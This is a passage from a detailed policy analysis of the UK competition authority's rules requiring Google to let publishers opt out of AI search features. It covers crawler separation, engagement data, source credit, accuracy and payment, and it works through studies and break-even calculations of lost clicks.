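The last step multiplies the yearly cost by about 0.73. One pound spent in each of years two to five is worth a total of £3.67 in year-one money, and dividing that by five gives an average of about £0.73 a year.

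Only the calculation that applies the 30% once comes close to the CMA's figure, and an exchange rate of $1.28 to the pound would bring it to almost exactly £25 million. The 30% must therefore be the extra volume that the new crawler fetches each month, which means Googlebot already downloads the equivalent of its entire index every month. The CMA's support for this is weak, because it cites research on how quickly Googlebot finds new sites, not on how often it returns to old ones. If Googlebot fetches 30% of the index each month and a new crawler adds 30% to that, the cost falls to about £7 million. The upper figure of £50 million is based on twice as much data.

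Either way, the cost to a single site is tiny. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages, so even £50 million a year is less than a tenth of a penny per page. Cloudflare's data shows that Google's crawlers account for around 4% of web traffic, so 30% more crawling would add about 1.2% to an average site's traffic. DMG Media and the Guardian's owner were probably right that they would hardly notice. The CMA answered that small costs add up across many sites, which is true but matters less when each site could avoid its share by blocking the new crawler.

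Cloudflare went further and argued that sites would probably be crawled less than they are today if they blocked some of Google's crawlers. But according to the CMA's evidence, Googlebot was crawling about as much in July 2025 as before AI Overviews became widespread, so crawling for AI seems to have added little to the load. A site that blocked the AI crawler would probably be crawled about as much as it is now.

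### Would the controls work as well?

The CMA could reject separate crawlers on cost alone only if its own controls were equally effective. If separate crawlers worked better, the CMA would have had to weigh the improvement against the cost.

DMG Media gave the fullest argument that separate crawlers would work better. Under the draft rule, it said, the CMA would have to keep checking whether Google's settings were detailed enough and easy to use, whether Google sorted the data according to each publisher's choice, and whether it later recombined the sorted data. Publishers cannot see how Google sorts data internally, so they would depend indefinitely on a regulator with limited resources. With separate crawlers, they could block the AI ones using their own software, and the design of Google's settings would matter much less.

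This is right about the settings but not about the data, because Google would still collect a page for search when its publisher had blocked it for AI, and somebody would have to check that the copy was used only for search. DMG Media argued that recombination would hardly arise, since Google would never collect a blocked page for AI. The CMA rejected the claim of better protection, saying that either remedy would require monitoring of Google's internal systems.

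DMG Media also pointed out that competition authorities usually prefer structural remedies when they review mergers, because these need less supervision. The comparison is weak because a division sold as part of a merger gets a new owner with different interests, whereas Google would own all the parts of a split crawler and have the same reasons to share data between them.

Publishers had a better argument, which concerned records. Websites log every crawler's visit, so with separate crawlers a publisher could see, in real time and without Google's help, when Google had fetched an article and for what purpose. DMG Media wanted these records for negotiations over payment. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* also favoured a split crawler because it would make Google's crawling more visible to publishers. But the same response describes how an AI company might store a copy of its index once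 a day and use it to ground many answers. The Guardian's logs would then show one visit, whether Google had used the article in one answer or 10,000.

The clearest advantage of separate crawlers is that they would help publishers sell access to their content. Under Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" model, a publisher can admit, refuse or charge each company's crawler from a single screen. A publisher that demanded payment from Googlebot would risk disappearing from search, but it could charge a crawler used only for AI without that risk. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could help such marketplaces, but thought that effective and efficient controls would achieve its aim without separate crawlers. This is the least convincing part of its answer, because the CMA expects the rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, yet a small site with no licensing staff may never bargain at all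 without a ready-made tool.

Other problems would affect both remedies. Cooper and Arnao thought publishers would need far more detailed oversight than existing systems provide before they could trust any control over training or grounding. A crawler named "Googlebot-train" would not solve this, because Google would decide which crawler to use for techniques that combine training and grounding. They also noted that many creators publish through other companies' platforms and cannot edit robots.txt or the server settings. Someone who posts videos on YouTube, which Google owns, could not block either Googlebot or a separate crawler.

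Researchers from Exeter, Düsseldorf and Leiden gave separation less support than a University of Exeter press release suggested. In *Response to the CMA Consultation on Proposed Conduct Requirements*, Andriychuk, Podszun and colleagues (2026) broadly supported the draft and recommended that the CMA set measurable outcomes for the rule and build in a formal review. They presented doubts about the opt-out as those of participants at the February roundtable, several of whom considered separation the only effective solution. The press release, *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*, attributes to the team itself the view that the opt-out may not be workable and that separation may be needed.

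Cloudflare also said customers had complained that Google-Extended and nosnippet failed to prevent unwanted uses of their content, but it gave no examples. Google maintained that the CMA had never found a technical failure in Google's controls. Documented failures would have been the strongest evidence against relying on them.

### The June decision and what remains possible

The CMA kept its January position, calling the two remedies "comparably effective" and its own more proportionate. It considered the extra data from separate crawlers unnecessary for its aim. It noted that some advocates of separation, including Cloudflare, had conceded that well-designed controls could still help publishers.

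The CMA's view on stopping misuse is reasonable, because separate crawlers would not remove the need to inspect Google's systems. But that view depends heavily on the inspection being thorough, and in June the CMA dropped the independent initial audit it had proposed in January. Separate crawlers would probably have done more to make publishers independent of Google.

Cloudflare had asked the CMA to commit to imposing separation quickly if Google failed to comply or the controls did not work. Guardian Media Group wanted a defined timetable and process for moving to a "plan B". The CMA promised neither and did not name separation among the further measures it might bring forward.

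The CMA could still legally require separate crawlers, because it must keep the rule's effectiveness under review and can impose or change requirements while Google remains designated. If publishers or the CMA found withheld pages appearing in AI answers, the controls would no longer count as an equally effective and cheaper alternative. The CMA would still have to consult again and show that separation was proportionate, and it would need a firmer cost estimate than those it used in 2026.

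## What Google must tell publishers and how it must credit them

Without separate crawlers, which would have left a record in every website's own logs, publishers depend on Google to tell them how it uses their pages and what they get in return. The publisher requirement therefore adds three duties to the opt-outs: Google has to explain how it uses Search Content, report how people respond to that content in AI answers, and credit the sources.

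Only the duty to explain extends beyond search to products such as Gemini. In its January consultation, the CMA reasoned that competition from other AI assistants would push Google to give publishers suitable data and credit in Gemini, but that Google Search faces no such pressure. This is optimistic, because AI assistants compete mainly for users, who may not care whether publishers get good data.

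### Explaining how Google uses content

The January draft would have required Google to provide "clear and detailed information" on how it uses Search Content for training and grounding, and to make the effect and scope of each control easy to understand. The CMA also wanted Google to tell publishers about any exceptions, with reasons, and to give examples of current uses that each control did and did not cover.

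Google objected that it might have to reveal to competitors how its AI products work. Platform Leaders, an advocacy group, supported openness about the controls but not about how AI products work in general. It considered that broader issue a matter for the government's work on AI and copyright.

The final rule uses a new term, "Explanatory Information", which must be clear, comprehensible and as user-friendly as possible, and must help publishers decide whether to use the controls. The CMA dropped the word "detailed". That may suit the owner of the gardening site, who has less need for an account of how Google builds a model than for a clear statement that Google-Extended does not keep her wisteria page out of AI Overviews. A national newspaper negotiating a licence would want more detail. Several publishers asked to be told how often Google crawls their content and for what purpose, but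 the CMA did not add this to the rule.

Google may leave out commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests. It must then tell the CMA what it has left out and why, but it does not have to tell publishers, who may not know that anything is missing. The CMA's notes say Google cannot withhold information just because it might lead publishers to opt out, or just because Google does not disclose it today. Without these limits, Google could have used the exception for almost any information it did not want to share.

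The BBC, the Guardian's owner and others wanted Google to notify publishers about the controls and any changes to them. Under the notes, Google should publicise the information, keep it up to date and act on feedback, but it would not have to contact every site owner. Google includes sites in AI answers by default, so the site of an owner who never reads its guidance stays included without the owner having chosen that.

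### How combined figures can hide a fall

Search Console has long given publishers three figures: impressions (how often a link to their site appears), clicks (how often someone follows it) and click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). In January 2026, these figures combined AI answers with ordinary results.

Suppose the gardener rewrites her page titles at the end of March, and more people click on her ordinary links in April. In the same month, Google starts giving fuller AI answers to gardening questions, and fewer people click on her links in those answers.

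| | March impressions | March clicks | March rate | April impressions | April clicks | April rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 15,000 | 750 | 5% | 15,000 | 900 | 6% |
| AI features | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| Combined | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |

With only the combined row, she would conclude that nothing had happened. The separate rows show that her new titles have made up for a 60% drop in visits from AI answers. That drop gives her a reason to consider opting out.

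Both the draft and final rules require Google to provide "clear and detailed metrics on user engagement" with Search Content in its AI features. The notes to both versions specify impressions, clicks and click-through rate for each publisher, fully separate from other search results and available through a common platform such as Search Console. In the draft notes, the CMA also expected the figures to help publishers with the "discoverability" of their content in AI features. The final notes mention only decisions about the controls, although the CMA still expects publishers to use the figures to improve their content.

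Even separate figures cannot show how many people would have clicked an ordinary link if there had been no AI answer. Measuring that would take an experiment like Google's own.

### Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode

The most common complaint about the data was that the draft allowed Google to report one set of figures for all its AI features in search. Sixteen respondents, including the BBC, Skyscanner and Trainline, wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some argued that people use the two features differently and that the features send different numbers of visitors to websites. A publisher that knew which feature brought it readers could tailor its content to that feature.

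Google answered that people move between the two in a single search, so separate counts would misrepresent what they do. It also said figures for each feature would be volatile and hard to compare over time, but the CMA removed the reason from the published decision. In January Google had said that it did not break down ordinary search results by feature either.

The argument about volatility is weak. Google could publish the separate figures alongside the total, and publishers who wanted a steadier number could use the total. The CMA reasoned that it was unclear what publishers would do with the extra detail, and in June it left the level of detail unchanged. This makes some sense given its decision to allow a single opt-out for both features, because a publisher that can only leave both mainly needs to know what they bring in together. But a combined AI figure can mislead in the same way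 as the combined row in the table. A rise in clicks from AI Overviews could hide a sharp fall in clicks from AI Mode, and the publisher would not know which feature to complain about.

### Are clicks from AI answers worth more?

Google has argued since August 2025 that AI Overviews send websites "higher quality" visits. It says people use the AI answer as a starting point, and those who then click are more interested and more likely to do something valuable, such as subscribe. Publishers told the CMA that they could not check this accurately. Their software could record what visitors did on the site, but could not reliably show whether they had come from an AI answer or an ordinary link.

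The draft left open whether Google would calculate a measure of quality itself or label the visits and let publishers do the calculation. Google opposed a new measure, saying that most publishers already had the tools they needed and that its competitors would not have to reveal their methods.

In June the CMA chose labels, and its final notes call for "a means by which publishers can easily identify those clicks". The gardener could then compare visitors from AI answers with visitors from ordinary links on whatever matters to her, such as newsletter sign-ups. If 5 of April's 100 visitors from AI answers signed up, and 27 of the 900 from ordinary links, the rates would be 5% and 3%. Google would be right that the AI visits were better. She might still be worse off than in March, when AI answers sent her 250 visitors, who would have produced 12 or 13 sign-ups at the same rate.

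Labelling is better than a score because a subscription newspaper, a shop and a hobby site want different things from a visitor, and publishers have little reason to trust Google's score of its own product. The CMA did not take up a request from the European Publishers Council and the News Media Association for Google to indicate whether a visit came from a person or a machine. That information will become more valuable as AI agents visit more sites, since an agent may read a page without seeing its adverts.

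### The data Google supplies now

Google's AI performance reports, introduced in June, reached all websites on 31 August, according to *Search Console AI Report* (Satish M, 2026). They broke down impressions by page, country, device and date, but didn't include clicks or search queries. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google still had nothing to announce about further data as of 2 November.

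On 1 December, two days before the deadline, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to Search Console for sites worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). One report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and another AI features in Discover. Google is also introducing "query groups", which sort the searches that led to a site's appearance into topics. Google says it cannot show individual queries for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. During the consultation, two news trade associations had asked for information about queries, but the CMA had not required it.

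These reports give totals for a site or page. They do not show what an individual visitor did after clicking, so they cannot replace the labels publishers need to judge quality.

Google accompanied the launch with a claim that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Early checks were less favourable:

- Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, looked at ten sites and found that the combined rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search.
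- Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that Google's claim did not hold for most of the websites he checked. AI impressions had risen on all of them between the two periods he compared, while click-through rates had fallen on most. He warned that his sites were not a fair sample of the web.

These results do not disprove Google's claim. Google counted sites, so a hobbyist's blog counted the same as a national newspaper, and many small sites could have high rates even if the sites that receive most of the clicks have low ones. The claim also implies that about half the sites do no better in AI features than in search overall. A click-through rate also does not show how many visits a site has lost, because a site can have a high rate on few impressions. Publishers can now look up their own figures and would do better to rely on those.

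### Credit for sources

Publishers told the CMA that credit in AI answers was often inconsistent or easy to miss. One wanted links in the text of the answer instead of behind an icon that opens a separate panel. Another wanted its logo and a headline link to be more prominent than the answer. The CMA accepted that people are less likely to click on a source they barely notice. Readers also need to know the source so they can check an answer.

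The draft would have required Google to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that it "sufficiently" credited Search Content. Under the notes, credit had to be accurate, and users needed a clear way to reach any content that made a "significant contribution" to the answer.

Many publishers considered "sufficiently" too vague and asked for a minimum standard or the word "prominent". Google objected to "significant contribution". An AI answer may draw on many overlapping pages, and Google said it might have to display dozens of sources, some irrelevant or unreliable, which could leave publishers with fewer clicks. If ten gardening sites all recommend pruning wisteria in July or August, it is hard to say which of them contributed significantly to an AI answer that repeats the advice.

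The CMA dropped both phrases in June. Google must now take reasonable steps to credit content "clearly" and "accurately" and give users a clear means of reaching it. The requirement for a way to reach the source is now firmer, because it has moved from the notes into the rule. The rule also now takes account of user experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources, which the draft had mentioned only in the notes. This helps Google, which can cite these factors if a publisher complains about a small link. The word "prominent" appears in neither the final rule nor its notes, although "clearly" may have some of the same effect.

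The CMA expected the new opt-out to improve how Google credits publishers even without a separate duty, because Google would have to give publishers a reason to stay once they could leave AI answers with little loss. Google made much the same argument against the duty, saying it already had an incentive to credit sources and the opt-out would strengthen that incentive.

The CMA thought this incentive would not be enough, given Google's scale, the pace of change in its AI features and the importance of credit to publishers and readers. The incentive is also doubtful because, if the gardener leaves, Google can answer the wisteria question from nine other sites and lose little. The threat of leaving works only if many publishers leave or if the one that leaves has something unique. Publishers also cannot respond to poor credit that they never see, and several said they lacked the data to monitor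 it. Readers need accurate links too, but they cannot opt out.

### Accuracy of answers and their sources

The rule requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers accurately, and to publish an explanation of how it tries to "ensure and measure" factual accuracy. It does not require Google's AI answers to be true. The AI answer that misreported the regional newspaper's story about the councillor contains both a factual error and inaccurate credit. If the newspaper had made the mistake and Google had repeated it faithfully, the answer would still be false, but the credit would be accurate.

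In January the CMA also expected Google to publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, to help publishers decide whether to stay in them. Google argued that the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals, help people manipulate its systems and be of no use to publishers. The CMA dropped this expectation in June. It noted that AI answers can never be completely accurate, that nobody could compare Google with companies that publish no such figures, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services.

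The last of these reasons is unconvincing, because outsiders have trouble producing such evidence without the figures. Google told the CMA that it measures accuracy internally by having human raters review sample AI Overviews and judge how well each is grounded in the material Google gave the model. The raters therefore check whether an answer matches its sources, but not whether the sources are right.

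In an independent 2026 analysis for the New York Times, the start-up Oumi assessed Google's AI Overviews using 4,326 factual questions from a standard AI test. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% the following February, after Google had moved to a newer model. However, the share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Google disputed the method. The questions are also harder than most searches, so the error rate in everyday use may be lower. The finding about links is more relevant to the CMA's rule, because readers cannot confirm an answer by following a link that does not fully support it.

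Two studies from 2025 tested AI assistants and chatbots, not AI Overviews or AI Mode. For *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious problems with sources in 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's.

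These figures are weak evidence about Google Search today, because the products differ and the models have since improved. But Gemini had plenty of competitors in 2025 and still did worst of the four, which counts against the CMA's expectation that competition would ensure that it credited publishers well.

### Why there is no complaints process

Like any user, a publisher that finds an error in an AI answer can click the "thumbs down" button beneath it and select "Not factually correct". Google receives hundreds of thousands of ratings a day worldwide and considers them in aggregate. The publisher gets no reply and cannot see what Google has learned from other people's reports.

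Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked for a fast way to report misleading uses of its content and have them corrected, along with alerts showing where its work appeared. The Guardian's owner and the press regulator Impress also wanted a process for corrections. The CMA agreed that errors could seriously damage a publisher's reputation and that the thumbs buttons had limitations, but it declined to require a dedicated process in either January or June.

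Its main objection was the cost of handling complaints, which could come from a material fraction of the billions of websites in Google's index. Staff would have to read each complaint and decide whether to act. The errors would also be hard to reproduce, because the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. The CMA thought a complaints process would add little for publishers who could withdraw the affected page.

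Most site owners would never complain, so the size of the index is a poor guide to the number of complaints. Google could also limit the process to owners it has verified in Search Console. In January, the CMA suggested a simpler tool for publishers to say why they had blocked a page, and pointed out that limiting it to verified owners would separate publishers' reports from those of ordinary users. Several respondents supported that tool, but the CMA did not require it either.

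Withdrawal is also an incomplete remedy, because it removes the newspaper's story from accurate answers as well as inaccurate ones. Until page-level control becomes compulsory in March 2027, a publisher may have no quick way to withdraw one page without losing its preview, and no right to have a complaint considered.

Google must at least explain how it monitors the accuracy of its credits and deals with factual errors. Under the final notes, it should also describe how publishers can "identify" inaccurate credit. The August summary, the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), instead refers to how publishers can "flag" inaccurate or missing credit. Flagging an error would help the newspaper more than finding it, but neither document requires Google to reply or correct the answer.

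## Whether opting out would pay, and the question of payment for content

A publisher that keeps its content out of AI answers also loses its links in them, and Google may still answer the same questions from other sites. Opting out can therefore win back lost visits or lose a few more, depending on how many clicks AI answers take from ordinary links and whether an answer disappears when one publisher opts out.

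### How many visits AI answers take away

Comparing searches with and without AI Overviews can be misleading, because people who ask simple factual questions might not have clicked on anything anyway. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who sees the AI answers. Google has run one, but the CMA withheld the main result.

The best public substitute is an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States and recorded their browsing for two weeks with a browser extension. For 374 participants, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest were sent to AI Mode, but so many dropped out or got around the change that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

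On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, and people for whom it was hidden made 0.61. AI Overviews cut these clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that ended without one from 54% to 72%. On searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which is strong evidence that the AI Overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a fall of about 40%.

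The loss across all searches is smaller, because AI Overviews appeared on only 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's sample. Their figures imply about 62.2 clicks per 100 searches without AI Overviews and 52.5 with them, a fall of about 16%. Participants did not search more often when they saw AI Overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

Other studies are observational. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing data from 900 US adults for March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in about 1% of those visits. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw. The gap remained after they allowed for the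 length and wording of queries, but they do not claim that AI Overviews caused it.

The experiment suggests that AI Overviews cause most of the gap in clicks. When Agarwal and Sen hid them, searches that would have triggered one produced nearly as many clicks as other searches (0.61 against 0.66). If AI Overviews mainly appeared on searches where people were unlikely to click anyway, those searches would still have produced far fewer clicks.

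*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, where AI Overviews presumably had no effect. It also found a loss of visits, though something else could have affected the English articles at the same time.

Industry figures are harder to interpret. Digiday reported evidence from the Professional Publishers Association that click-through rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year for many of its members' brands, even where their rankings were stable. But publishers with large losses have more reason to report them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so they cannot explain any decline before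 then.

Some evidence points the other way. AdExchanger cites data from Semrush, a search marketing company, on searches with AI Overviews. The share that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may have learned to use the links, or Google may have extended AI Overviews to searches where people click more. The CMA also found that the click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025, but it withheld both rates.

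Google's public reply is mostly about total visits and their quality. Erickson, a Google vice president, writes in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* that Google's links, including those in AI answers, drive "billions of clicks to websites every day". That is compatible with the experiments, because Google could send billions of clicks a day and still send fewer than it would without AI Overviews. If the remaining visits are more valuable, as Google claims, publishers' income falls by a smaller percentage than their clicks. But each remaining visit would have to be worth about 60% more to make up for a 38% fall in clicks.

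### A publisher's break-even point

The experiments removed the whole AI answer, whereas a publisher can remove only its own content. A simple calculation shows why this matters. It uses four quantities:

- *a* is the rate at which people click the publisher's ordinary link when there is no AI answer.
- *b* is the rate for that link when there is an AI answer.
- *c* is the rate for the publisher's link inside the answer.
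- *p* is the chance that the answer disappears if the publisher withdraws.

A publisher that stays gets *b* + *c* clicks. If it leaves, it loses *c*, and its ordinary link gets *a* clicks if the answer disappears or *b* if Google answers from other sources. The average is *b* + *p*(*a* − *b*), where *p* is the probability that the answer disappears. Leaving therefore gains clicks only if *p*(*a* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

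With the rates that Chapekis and colleagues found, *a* is 15%, *b* is 8% and *c* is 1%, so *p* must be above about 14%. These rates are for all the sites on a page together. Suppose one publisher receives a fifth of each kind of click. For every 1,000 searches, its ordinary link would get 30 visits without an AI answer and 16 with one, and its link inside the answer would get 2. The table shows the effect of leaving in three cases, using invented values of *p*.

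| Publisher | Chance that the answer disappears | Visits if it stays | Visits if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening site whose advice nine others repeat | 2% | 18 | 16.3 |
| Regional newspaper with an exclusive story | 50% | 18 | 23 |
| Four such publishers leaving together | 60% | 72 | 97.6 |

The gardener loses visits by opting out because Google can get the pruning dates elsewhere, while the newspaper gains because Google may have nothing else to base an answer on, at least until rivals rewrite the story. Google could perhaps replace any one of the four publishers, but together they supply most of what it needs. A large media group with many sites could be in the same position.

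The threshold is uncertain because Agarwal and Sen's figure of 0.38 includes clicks from anywhere on the page, including on links inside the AI Overview. The threshold would be about 4% if those links accounted for 0.01 clicks per search, and about 18% if they accounted for 0.05.

The effect of opting out also varies between sites. A site far down the ordinary results might get 2% of the ordinary clicks but a fifth of the clicks inside the AI answer. Per 1,000 searches, that is 1.6 visits from its ordinary link and 2 from the answer, or 3.6 in total. Without the answer, its ordinary link would get only 3, so this site would lose visits by opting out even if the answer were certain to disappear. Sites in the first few results have more to gain, because in the experiment they recovered most of the lost clicks.

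The calculation leaves out the value of each visit and of readers seeing the publisher's name without clicking. It also assumes that Google either shows the answer or doesn't, when Google might show a worse one. But it shows why publishers have trouble acting together. If Google drops the answer because the newspaper opted out, every site on the page gets more ordinary clicks, including rivals that stayed in, so each publisher would do best if another one opted out instead.

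### Few websites have left so far

Google opened its opt-out to all websites on 31 August 2026, and over the next eleven weeks Liu looked for signs that sites were using it. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so he inferred an opt-out when a site kept its place in the ordinary results but stopped appearing as a source in AI Overviews. He focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked at least one AI crawler, because they seemed most likely to opt out, and compared them with 180,000 that blocked none.

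After a week, more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with full records were still being cited. By mid-November, the share of sites that went uncited had not risen among either large or small sites. Liu also followed the same sites on the same searches before and after the change. The typical site that blocked Google-Extended was cited slightly more often afterwards, relative to sites that blocked nothing. The one owner known to have used the setting, a search marketing firm called Zyppy, reported that its appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour.

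Liu concludes that most sites had stayed in AI Overviews for reasons other than the search traffic they would have lost by leaving. That fits the break-even calculation, in which most sites lose by opting out on their own. But eleven weeks is a short time, and Google did not show publishers their clicks from AI features until December, so many may have been waiting for those figures. The study used American results pages and could easily have missed publishers that withdrew one section of a site. Page-by-page control, which would let a newspaper withdraw only its exclusives, is also still to come.

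### The CMA's estimate of the benefits

In January the CMA recognised that publishers might rarely use the control, because opting out could still harm them. It expected the control to have "a disciplining role" on Google even if rarely used, and it identified three kinds of benefit.

The proposed requirements could increase publishers' income. Publishers could test how AI Overviews affect their visits and subscriptions, then keep out the articles that lose the most. Better data would help them decide what to write and what to charge. They could also bargain from a stronger position, and one publisher described withholding consent as its main source of leverage.

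The second was that publishers with more secure income would invest more in new work, which would benefit readers and, for news and health information, people who never read it. The third was that if Google had to pay for content or give publishers better links, its cost advantage over other AI companies would shrink, and those companies might offer users better products.

The CMA put figures on the first two:

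- It estimated UK publishers' digital revenue at £3.5 billion to £9 billion a year. Supporting 0.2% of it would be worth £6 million to £17 million a year.
- It took an academic estimate of the value people get from free online content beyond what they pay, and removed the share belonging to the largest platforms. Supporting 0.2% of the rest would be worth £26 million to £94 million a year.

Both results depend on the 0.2%, which is an assumption. The CMA explained that Google Search, without Discover, supplies about 28% of publishers' traffic, so 0.2% of revenue corresponds to about 0.7% of their visits from Google. It compared this 0.7% with the loss from AI Overviews but withheld the figures. If AI Overviews cut all Google clicks by about 16%, a rough estimate based on the American experiment, publishers would need to recover about 4% of the lost clicks.

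Liu's results suggest that little of this modest-sounding amount will come from publishers leaving. Most would have to come from better links, better use of data or payments from Google to keep publishers from leaving. These are plausible, but the CMA had no direct evidence of their size.

The benefits and costs are also closer than they first appear, because the CMA averaged total benefits over four years (£32 million to £111 million a year) but costs over five (up to £40 million a year). Averaged over five years, the benefits are about £26 million to £89 million a year. The CMA acknowledges in a footnote that the maximum cost is above the bottom of this range but below its midpoint. Almost all of the cost is for building and running the new control. Google estimated that the information and attribution duties would cost no more than £3.5 million a year.

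Users might also lose if AI answers became worse. The CMA calculated that even a few extra seconds of searching on affected queries could cost them millions of pounds a year, but it thought the risk small because Google could replace withdrawn content from its large index or pay to keep it. Agarwal and Sen offer some support for the CMA's view, since participants who saw no AI Overviews were as satisfied with their searches as those who did. However, the CMA also cited Google figures showing that AI Overviews cut search time by 15% and raised satisfaction by 23%. These figures deserve less weight because the CMA took them from a training company's article that cited a marketing firm.

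The CMA's reassurance to users weakens its case that opting out would help publishers. If Google can easily replace the content a publisher withdraws, AI answers will stay good, but the publisher will have little to bargain with. Users and publishers can both benefit only if a minority of publishers are hard to replace and Google pays them not to opt out.

Google told the CMA that it had overstated the benefits, mainly by overestimating how much traffic publishers get from Google. Two other respondents thought the estimate was too low because it left out benefits to people and businesses other than publishers. In June the CMA kept its estimate without gathering more evidence on this point, reasoning that the benefits it had not counted outweighed any such error by Google's account. Its conclusion that the rule is proportionate is reasonable because the costs are low for a company of Google's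 size, but the figures cannot show that the benefits will be "potentially very large".

### Why Google does not have to pay

The 2024 Act would let the CMA require Google to trade on fair and reasonable terms, including terms about payment. The CMA chose to start with control, information and credit, which it saw as a precondition for negotiation.

Some publishers replied that they still could not withhold their content in practice, because AI Overviews take up so much of the results page. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? asked the CMA to bring forward its work on payment. Two academics, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, proposed a compulsory licensing scheme. They argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined an EU copyright directive that gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. In *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*, Stronach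 quotes Tim Cowen of the Movement for an Open Web as saying the UK rule "doesn't provide a mechanism for monetisation". Cowen added that publishers struggle to work out what their content is worth to AI companies.

Without further rules, the newspaper in the break-even example could expect payment. It gets 18 visits per 1,000 searches if it stays and 23 if it leaves, so Google would have to offer it at least the value of those five extra visits. The gardener would lose by leaving, so Google has no reason to pay her. A right to refuse therefore helps publishers with distinctive content far more than it helps the rest.

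Google says it already supports publishers through the visits it sends and through voluntary deals. Erickson lists several:

- An AI pilot pays more than 200 news publications worldwide for enhanced rights and delivery of their content. They include the Guardian, according to Press Gazette.
- A programme called Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications for displaying their content in Search, including in AI features.
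- A newer pilot covers websites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to AI answers through grounding. Liu cites trade press reports that Google pays about a hundred invited publishers in this way.

These deals show that Google can pay for content in AI answers and measure, at least roughly, how much that content contributes. But they let Google choose whom to pay. Erickson prefers cooperation across the industry to "top-down, fragmented regulations", though he makes that argument about technical standards for managing rights. A general duty to pay would raise the problem Google described over attribution. If ten gardening sites give the same pruning dates, somebody would have to decide whether to pay all ten, and how much.

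Payments could raise Google's costs, and users might bear some of them. The CMA expected the value of better-funded content to more than offset these costs. That is more likely if the money goes to publishers that would otherwise produce less, but the largest deals may not go to those publishers.

### The final offer mechanism

The 2024 Act includes a final offer mechanism for settling disputes over price. The designated firm and the other party each submit an offer on payment, and the CMA must choose one of the two.

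Suppose a newspaper group asks Google for £3 million a year, Google offers £1 million, and the CMA thinks a fair price is about £1.5 million. The CMA would probably choose Google's offer because it is closer. If the group had asked for £1.8 million, it would probably have won. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, and both may prefer to settle before the CMA decides.

Publishers cannot use the mechanism now. The publisher requirement does not cover fair payment terms, so the CMA would first have to consult on and impose a conduct requirement that does. Google would then have to break that requirement and fail to comply with a CMA order to put the breach right. Even then, the CMA could use the mechanism only if its other powers could not resolve the problem within a reasonable time.

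All this could take years, so the mechanism is more useful as a threat. The CMA noted that Australia's mandatory bargaining code for news led to voluntary agreements. But the threat is weak until the CMA at least proposes a rule on payment, because the mechanism can be used only after Google breaks such a rule.

The CMA has not proposed a payment requirement. It is now willing to consider payment before its planned 12 months of monitoring end, but it has not said what would persuade it to do so. The number of opt-outs would be a poor test, since a publisher might stay in because it is satisfied, has no bargaining power or has been paid by Google. The number of new deals, their prices and the kinds of publisher that get them would be more informative, and the CMA has the power to demand that information from Google.

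### The European investigation

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 9 December 2025. According to Liu, it is examining whether Google gave publishers any way to keep their content out of AI Overviews. It is also examining whether Google compensates them fairly, according to The Keyword's *Google tests AI-powered article overviews with publishers*.

Unlike the CMA, the European Commission would have to prove that Google broke competition law before it could order a remedy. But it is already looking at compensation, which the CMA has postponed. If the Commission found that Google should have paid publishers, its reasoning would not bind the CMA, but British publishers could cite it when negotiating with Google or asking the CMA to act.

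## Fair ranking of search results

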